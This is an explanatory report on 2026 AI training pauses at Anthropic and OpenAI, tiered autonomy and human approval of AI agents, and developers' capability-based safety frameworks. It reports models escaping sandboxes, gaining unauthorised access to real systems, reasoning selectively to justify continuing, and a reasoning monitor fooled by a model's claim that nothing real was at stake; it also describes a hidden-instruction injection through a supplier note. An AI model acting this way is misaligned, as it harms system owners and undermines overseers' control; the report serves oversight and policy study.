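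An experiment suggests that the freeze addressed a real danger and that the month spent repairing flawed training environments was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that the company knew allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The simulations may not match real conditions, and Anthropic does not think that flawed environments explain every incident.

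The same spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal work. Most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not specify the criteria in its account.

The summer pauses had a more obvious trigger. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environment, which had internet access by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

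Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal cyber tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Lower-risk training could continue, and customers kept access to released models. The company restarted its internal tests once it had a monitor that could block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. Outside tests resumed under new practices on isolation, written limits for the model and live monitoring. By 31 August, most RL was running again, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

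These conditions concerned containment, and Anthropic was still investigating why the models had behaved as they did. In a later assessment, it withdrew its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures and concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident, Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

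The case for restarting therefore rests heavily on the new monitors. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A slower monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic never found a single root cause, so requiring a full explanation before any restart might have kept some work on hold indefinitely. But the end of the pause is best understood as a judgment that Anthropic could contain the behaviour, not that it had eliminated it.

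### A delay with no incident behind it

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. The events of the summer had presumably made everyone at Anthropic more aware of the risks, but the company still chose to delay before something went wrong.

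Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to other work, including alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The models already on sale remained available.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. A six-week pause may delay a model by less than six weeks, however, because staff can use the time to prepare. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, says that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest competitor.

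The condition for ending the pause is vague. Pretraining can begin in January at the earliest, and the standard for security and alignment is higher than the one Anthropic had in November, but Amodei announced the delay without giving a measure of either. If pretraining begins in January, after the six weeks have passed, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic has met the standard.

Anthropic introduced a recurring limit at the same time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year, the waits would total 56 days, but researchers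 could use the previous model during each wait, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. Amodei describes the wait as experimental and a small first step. Unlike the other long pauses, it has a trigger and an end date that Anthropic set in advance, although Anthropic will presumably decide which models count.

Developers also delay models for ordinary commercial reasons. If Google, Meta or xAI holds back a model because it performs poorly or because a data centre is late, that is not a voluntary pause in the sense used here, because the company would have had to wait anyway. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such delays from voluntary pauses. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages in any case. If so, the pause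 slowed it very little. Moving more than 100 specialists to other work is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked two outside groups to study the July incident: METR, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Redwood Research, which does AI safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted them to events between 7 and 13 July. They wrote 91 pages about that week, and OpenAI's own 37-page report covered the whole period.

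The week included the break-in at Hugging Face, so it was a sensible choice for studying the models' behaviour. But it was a poor basis for judging the company's response, because it left out the warning signs in May and the discovery on 19 July. It also ended before any of the pauses began, so the two groups could not have confirmed from that week's events that RL stopped for two weeks or that OpenAI met its conditions for restarting.

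METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Preparing for the review led Anthropic to find a fourth incident before METR had reported anything. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three. While gathering material for METR in August, it noticed transcripts that this search had missed, which included the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

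Here too, the review covers the incidents. Neither published description of the reviewers' task includes approving a restart. The companies decided when each pause could end, as the table shows.

| Pause in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Exit condition | Who decided | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training environments | Changes to RL environments, for about a month | Training itself, as far as Anthropic's account shows | Repaired environments pass a new review | Anthropic | A month of rebuilding |
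| OpenAI, July and August | Break-in at Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | RL on models meant for release, for two weeks; largest run; some Astra work | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Stronger security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Delay, and monitoring at about 20% of the computing watched |
| Anthropic, July and August | Unauthorised access during cyber tests | Cyber tests; higher-risk RL for several weeks | Lower-risk training, released models | Live monitors and new testing practices | Anthropic | Weeks of delay to some training |
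| OpenAI, September and October | Agent reached the internet | All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Gap closed and more red-teaming | OpenAI | At most about five weeks |
| Anthropic, November to January | None; a higher standard | Pretraining of the next model | Released models | Better security and alignment; January at the earliest | Anthropic | At least six weeks; more than 100 staff moved |

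### The complaint that pauses are ad hoc and unverifiable

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes him as wanting "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Adler also said in early September that the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. The companies could point to new isolation and monitoring, but OpenAI's second escape later that month suggests he was right about at least OpenAI.

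Pauses have become a little more predictable since then. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff know beforehand when to hold back. The companies still improvise the longer pauses, and outsiders can't tell from what either has published which future event will halt a training run, or for how long.

Verification is the harder problem. The week OpenAI announced its two-week pause, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and much of that pause had probably happened before the report. The two statements may be compatible if Anthropic did not consider a partial pause to be slowing down, but nobody outside the company could have known about the pause at the time.

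This secrecy also feeds suspicion about motives. Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, and describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers to a more capable rival. In the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, one participant asks whether OpenAI was pausing only some of its training, and another brings up its finances. A pause with a commercial motive can still make models safer, but a company that pauses mainly for appearances has little reason to wait for a demanding test before resuming.

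Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputes that outsiders should be able to verify pauses. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed case by case, from pacing across the industry, which it agrees should be verifiable. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence of acting before a common scheme exists, but it does not explain why a company acting alone could not let an auditor confirm that a run had stopped.

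Some of StanislavKrym's commenters think that concern for reputation can partly substitute for an auditor. Jacob Young argues that if Anthropic secretly carried on after such a public statement, someone inside would probably expose it. That is plausible for an outright lie, since many employees would know whether a large pretraining run had begun. It is less reassuring about the conditions for ending a pause, because an employee who thinks the company restarted on weak evidence has only a disagreement to report.

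Anthropic has done more than promise to be honest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. He describes the company's measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise. An evaluator could confirm that pretraining had not started in November and read the security tests before pretraining starts in January. But the public would depend on what the evaluator is free to publish, and Anthropic could restart over the evaluator's objection.

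## How do companies decide what an AI agent may do alone?

A company that uses agents can often avoid a full pause by withdrawing permission for some actions and leaving the rest. The wholesaler's €500 threshold is a simple case, with one autonomy tier for small payments and another for large ones. Larger firms have formalized the same idea with scores, named levels and lists of actions no agent may take.

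### From a list of actions to a tier

A tiering scheme starts with a list of what the agent can do. The wholesaler's agent might read invoices, match them to orders, release payments, email suppliers and update suppliers' bank details. Listing these separately helps because one agent can do both harmless and dangerous things.

The firm then scores each action. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its guidance on agents in May 2026. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates the factors that make an error more harmful from those that make it more likely. An error does more harm if the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, if it can change things as well as read them, and if its changes are hard to undo. Errors are more likely when the task is complex, when the agent plans its own steps, or when it reads material from outsiders,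 who may have hidden instructions in it.

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details by mistake, a clerk can restore the old account number in a minute, but any money sent to the wrong account in the meantime may be gone. The wholesaler should therefore score the action's possible consequences as well as the action itself.

Next, the scores have to produce a tier, and a simple average can hide a serious risk. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, access to systems and the number of people an error could affect. An agent with eleven 1s and a single 3 averages about 1.2, which looks safe. Liu and colleagues therefore put any agent with a 3 in the top tier. (They also use the average to separate the lower two tiers, but under their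 rules it never changes the result, since a single 2 is already enough for the middle tier.)

This method is cautious, but imprecise when a firm applies it to whole agents. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which puts an agent in the top tier whether it buys office supplies or warehouses. Scoring each action separately lets the wholesaler treat a €20 payment differently from a €20,000 one.

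Each tier then needs a human check. A firm may let the agent act alone and audit a sample afterwards, or require approval first. In July 2026, JPMorganChase sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The response adds two stricter options: approval by two people and an outright ban. The bank describes these as parts of a control framework it is still building.

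Finally, the firm can promote or demote the agent based on its record. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the Santander AI Lab, proposes five levels of authority for agents in finance, though the proposal is not the bank's policy. A promotion requires a person's approval, evidence from stress tests and a time limit, whereas a violation can trigger an immediate demotion. It is sensible to make promotion harder than demotion, because a wrongly promoted agent can lose a lot of money, while demoting one by mistake wastes some clerical time.

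A good record can be weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that gets 0.5% of payments wrong has about a 37% chance of making 200 in a row without an error, but only about a 5% chance of making 600. A run of 600 clean payments is therefore a much better reason to give the agent more autonomy. Even then, a record built on small invoices is little evidence of how the agent will handle large ones, and any error that nobody noticed is counted as a success.

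### Levels of autonomy and scope of access

Several schemes borrow from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the role left to the user. The table applies these levels to the wholesaler.

| Level | User's role | What the payment agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the clerk asks; the clerk plans the work and makes the decisions |
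| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the clerk can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and runs the payments, but asks the clerk for advice and preferences, such as which suppliers to pay first |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a payment that needs a signature |
| 5 | Observer | Pays everything; the clerk can read the log or switch the agent off |

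The wholesaler's agent is at level 4 because of its €500 threshold. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, whereas developers' capability thresholds depend on what a model can do. Even a simple agent can safely run at level 5 if it only does sums.

The last example shows why the autonomy level alone is a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on an agent's tools. The consultancy Gartner similarly separates an agent's ability to act from the scope of its access. According to Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), failures are most likely when firms confuse the two. An agent that can read every contract and bank statement but change nothing has broad access and little ability to act. One that can pay a single supplier up to €500 has narrow access but more ability to act. The first could leak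 the company's secrets and the second could lose €500 at a time, so they need different controls.

Gartner's four levels are observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously. The first two are read-only, a restriction that Feng and colleagues mostly leave to a separate decision about tools. The third requires approval for every action, which is stricter than Feng and colleagues' level 4. The wholesaler's agent therefore spans two of Gartner's levels, the third for large payments and the fourth for small ones. Gartner's levels are easier to turn into a list of controls, while Feng and colleagues' better describe what the clerk does. Companies using either still need to record access separately.

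Gartner also warns against applying the same controls to every agent. Strict controls on simple agents slow work down and lead employees to build their own tools without permission, while loose controls on autonomous agents make accidents more likely. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after an incident. Gartner sells advice on the subject, so its forecast deserves less weight than a count of actual failures would.

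### What three companies forbid

IMDA's 2026 framework describes how particular companies limit their agents. The companies supplied the material, so it is better evidence of what they intend than of how well the limits work.

Dayos, a software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

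- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fall in the lowest tier. The agent resolves them with the employee who asked, and a reviewer later audits a sample.
- Another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix.
- The agent may not touch the remaining 10%: production deployments (changes to live software), security changes and changes to permissions.

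These tiers are less distinct than the percentages make them look. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting someone access usually means modifying a permission. Mistakes in the lowest tier can also do lasting damage, although Dayos reasons that they cannot because every action there is reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, undoing the reset will not recover whatever the impostor copied before the audit.

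Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to read a customer's tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where the customer's wealth came from. The agents may not decide whether to accept a customer or lend to one, and they may not assign risk ratings. Only a predefined workflow can trigger them. A person reviews the assessment of the documents and approves the final memo.

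The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at the highest levels must wait until MSD has software that enforces its policies while the agent runs. MSD's firmest limit is on agents that come built into other companies' software. By default, these may not act outside that software, since their makers may never have tested them across several systems.

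The number of firms with anything comparable is uncertain. In a survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, published by the consultancy Deloitte in January 2026, only 21% reported a mature governance model for agents. 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. Deloitte's idea of mature governance includes clear boundaries on what an agent may decide alone, live monitoring and audit trails. A firm with tiers but no monitoring could therefore be among the other 79%, and the share with some form of tiering may be well above 21%. However, respondents were rating their own companies' programmes and may have been too generous.

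### What an approval step is worth

The value of a tier depends on how well its human check works, as an invented example shows. Suppose a large firm's agent makes 1,000 payments a day, of which 900 average $200 and 100 average $4,000. If 0.5% of each kind go entirely to the wrong place, the expected loss is:

- small payments: 900 × $200 × 0.005 = $900 a day
- large payments: 100 × $4,000 × 0.005 = $2,000 a day

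The total loss is $2,900 a day. If people approve the large payments and catch 80% of the errors, the loss on those payments falls to $400 and the total falls to $1,300. If the approvers are tired and catch only 20%, the total is $2,500.

At three minutes per payment, approving the large ones takes five hours a day. Good approvers save $320 per hour of work, and tired ones save $80. Checking the small payments as well would take another 45 hours and, even at an 80% catch rate, save only $720, or $16 an hour. A threshold makes sense because, below a certain payment size, checking probably costs more than the errors.

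The example also shows why approvers get tired. With 100 large payments a day and an error rate of 0.5%, they see one wrong payment every two days. The other 199 payments in those two days are fine, so approving without looking is almost always right.

### Do people catch the agent's mistakes?

Recent experiments suggest that catch rates well below 80% are realistic. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an agent. Each made twelve decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The volunteers worked with one of four displays:

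| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

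Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display's advantage over the full log is uncertain, since the study's plausible effects range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more.

If the payment approvers performed like the volunteers, they would catch 45% of errors with the ordinary display, leaving a daily loss of $2,000. With the best display, they would catch about 76%, leaving a loss of about $1,380, but they would hold up about 14 legitimate large payments a day, compared with about 8 with the ordinary one. Real approvers might catch fewer errors because only one payment in 200 is wrong, whereas half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. On the other hand, they would know their suppliers, while the volunteers were judging unfamiliar scenarios.

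In a second experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nothing signals a problem. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether they have checked properly.

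Seeing the agent fail helped participants catch later defects only briefly, if at all. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the pattern is worrying for a firm whose agent makes 199 correct payments between errors. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' earlier interviews described the same shift from checking to trust once the agent seemed to be doing a good job.

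The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If a firm's approvers must fill in a form to reject a payment but can accept one with a click, their checks are probably worse as a result.

In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Oversight may also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent erodes the skills it requires. For example, a clerk who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years may no longer recognize a suspicious one.

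### How a firm can test its approvers

IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond, because few overrides and quick answers can indicate rubber-stamping. A study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for tracking response time. Its participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The override rate is harder to interpret. In the payments example, a perfect approver would reject one large payment in 200, so their override rate would be almost the same as that of someone who approved everything.

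A more direct test is to plant errors. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend regular exercises on realistic cases to keep reviewers competent. The firm could mix ten forged invoices a week into the approval queue and block them after review. Within a month, it would have a good idea whether its approvers catch closer to 80% or 20% of them. It could not learn this from the ten or so real errors in that time, because it may never find out about the ones the approvers missed.

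Regulators and banks increasingly doubt that people can approve everything an agent does. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB's June 2026 consultation favoured having people control an agent's boundaries instead of its individual decisions. The FSB reasoned that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. JPMorganChase likewise wants automatic controls alongside human review.

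Some evidence suggests that automatic controls can do better. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records where an agent's files came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. For one agent, it reduced the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0% and interfered only slightly with legitimate work. The researchers tested it on their own scenarios, and such a monitor can enforce only clearly stated limits. But if the wholesaler can write a rule, such as holding any payment to an account that changed in the past week, software can apply it consistently to every invoice. The clerk will then have fewer cases to review, and a larger share of them will deserve attention.

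### Where tiers fail

Tiers work best when each action is separate, but an agent's actions are often connected. Even with good approvers, $900 of the remaining $1,300 in the payments example comes from small payments that nobody checks. A forger who learns the wholesaler's threshold can send ten invoices for €499 and collect €4,990 without the clerk reviewing any of them. A limit on the running total would help. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, caps the total its payroll agent can transfer in each monthly cycle, and secure hardware blocks anything above the cap.

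A running total doesn't help when different kinds of action combine. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who sees only the last step. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the improved display.

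Agents that call other agents create a similar problem. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents may update supplier records and another may pay any supplier on record. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agents send money to anyone. Liu and colleagues would give every agent in a group the tier of its riskiest member. That addresses this problem but also imposes heavy checks on agents that only read invoices. JPMorganChase suggests that agents should not trust one another automatically. Under that rule, a payment request would have to pass its own check regardless of its sender.

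Agents can cause harm together without communicating. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit-scoring components that assessed two equally creditworthy groups, one of which had short credit histories. Every component treated applicants with the same score alike, so each passed its own fairness check. But the components marked applicants down for uncertainty, and a shared signal about losses made them all more cautious over time. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the simulation also monitored the overall gap and reduced the authority of the most cautious components, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The simulation measured the gap perfectly and without delay, which a real bank could not expect to do. Still, the problem would not have shown up in any single agent's score.

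The remaining weakness is that agents tend to accumulate permissions. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts one session, but approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. After a year, a developer may have granted dozens of permissions that each made sense at the time but that nobody has reviewed together. Tencent limits the danger by having CodeBuddy ask again when an approved command takes a suspicious form.

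Managers have reasons to loosen limits as well. Dayos plans to reconsider its ban on some top-tier actions as safeguards improve, which may be right, since agents are improving quickly. But the savings from raising an agent's level appear at once, while the reasons for lowering it usually become clear only after an accident. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, which would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings change. More simply, the wholesaler could let its €500 allowance expire every six months. To keep it, a manager would have to show how many payments had gone wrong, and the clerk would approve every payment until then.

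## Do developers keep the limits they tie to a model's capability?

The wholesaler can judge its payment agent by its record, because a bad payment costs it a few hundred euros. Developers worry about failures so severe that even one would be unacceptable, so they tie some of their limits to what a model can do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds (measured levels of ability). If a test shows that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop.

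The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same form, in which a company sets its thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each, and is prepared to pause development or release if the safeguards are missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' frameworks, also describes conditions for halting development. The main attraction is that a company writes the rule before it knows which model will trigger it and before anyone has promised that model to customers.

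OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how a test result becomes a decision:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide its abilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards and the remaining risk, and the panel recommends whether to go ahead.
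4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.

OpenAI's rules require adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" capability level, and also during development at the "Critical" level. Both levels concern only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Thresholds for AI research and independent action

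Two kinds of threshold are most relevant to autonomy. One covers models that can do AI research, since they could help create more capable models faster. The other covers models that act against their developer's wishes. The table compares Anthropic's February 2026 framework with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| | AI research | Independent action | Who decides | What allows a departure |
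|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | A model with wide access to sensitive assets could manipulate the training or deployment of its successors | Anthropic's management; its board and trust must approve some reports | Stronger safeguards depend on competitors adopting them or on a clear lead |
| OpenAI | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | No threshold of its own | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | A rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards |
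| Google DeepMind | A model substantially accelerates AI progress or fully automates a research team's work | A model reasons well enough to undermine human control | Internal governance councils | Adoption may depend on other companies adopting similar measures |

A developer would probably reach Anthropic's research threshold before OpenAI's Critical one. Anthropic's threshold involves compressing two years of progress into one, which doubles the pace. OpenAI's measure of pace requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months, such as producing a new generation of model in four weeks instead of twenty. The baselines differ, but a developer whose research had doubled in speed could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's.

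Reaching Anthropic's threshold triggers much less than reaching OpenAI's. Anthropic says it will pursue the relevant goals on a public list that it describes as non-binding, whereas OpenAI must halt development under its framework until it has specified adequate safeguards. Comparing thresholds alone would be misleading, because a low threshold with mild consequences can restrain a company less than a high one with severe consequences.

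OpenAI loosened its limits on independent action in 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a category. The 2025 version split up that category and kept thresholds only for self-improvement. Acting for long periods without direction and resisting shutdown became "research categories", which have no thresholds, because OpenAI thought their threat models were not mature enough. The company still has to document its safeguards against a model misbehaving on its own if the model reaches High or Critical in another area, such as hacking, but a high degree of independence alone does not trigger any requirements.

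### Who decides, and what rivals can change

OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can act without its advice, and may accept any remaining risk. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The chief executive can therefore decide whether a model has met a rule and also approve a new rule, although OpenAI's board may reverse a decision.

Keeping these limits also depends on the staff who do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month before it had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

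OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements in an area where a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI required a 9 while a rival released a similar model with a 4, OpenAI could drop to a 5 and still be the more careful of the two. The requirement to stay ahead prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards. The condition about overall risk restricts OpenAI less than it seems to, because once one dangerous model has been released, a second may add little risk.

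Fortune (2025) contrasted this clause with OpenAI's earlier promise to release nothing above "medium risk". The change may be smaller than it sounds, since the earlier limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. But that limit did not depend on what competitors had released.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The company presented it as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It also promised to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time, but version 3.0 removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

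*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares the two versions. The old promise already had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have argued to the US government for regulation.

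Before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with modest safeguards and will add more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to commit to protecting the weights of more capable models from theft by a government, but now recommends this protection to the whole industry instead.

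Some commitments remain unconditional:

- Anthropic will keep its current protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on the model's use, access controls and security measures.
- Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk, with its reasons for going ahead.
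- If a model reaches the threshold for sabotage, it will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them.
- It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

The last of these is a rare kind of competitor clause, one that raises safeguards. It would help most if at least one company were ahead of Anthropic on safeguards, and not at all if every company waited for another to move. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unconditional commitments.

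Anthropic's reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If three companies are close together and the most careful one stops for a year, the other two will still build their models. The careful company will lose its influence and much of its ability to study the most advanced systems, and the least careful will determine how fast the field moves. A second reason is that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers an expensive pause, staff will be tempted to find that it has not.

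The first argument is strongest against a long pause. Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November shows that it considers a delay of at least six weeks acceptable, so the argument does not rule out every promise to stop. The company could have kept a promise to pause for a limited period, long enough for governments and competitors to respond. The second argument is more general, but it applies to any rule with burdensome consequences, including a law. The usual answer is to have someone else do the testing.

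Critics objected that people had relied on the promise. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and that others had chosen careers on that basis. They also argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that dropping the implied promise to pause is its biggest change. He replies that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. His earlier writing, he says, presented such commitments as a step towards regulation and discussed exceptions for reckless competitors. Political support for slowing AI then fell short of what he had hoped. This is a fair defence of his own record but a weaker defence of the company's, because Williams and Freund find that Anthropic did not correct people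 who thought the promise was binding. Anthropic had a reputation for setting a firm limit, although a footnote contained an exception.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly, but then concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, but they still think a pause would have warned the public far more effectively than a Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and then defends going ahead. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei called for legislation in the months after they wrote, which partly answers that criticism.

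Anthropic paused higher-risk training in the summer of 2026 and delayed its next model in November, although it had dropped the promise that might have required such steps. But hacking had never been a formal category in the policy, only an ability that Anthropic was assessing, and version 3.0 removed even the references to it without explanation. About five months after that version, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The summer pause was therefore a response to incidents for which the framework had no threshold.

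### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

Under its framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level in hacking, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reached that level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without a person's help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical standard. The framework's examples of safeguards covered only the High level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

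Events in 2026 moved faster than that:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
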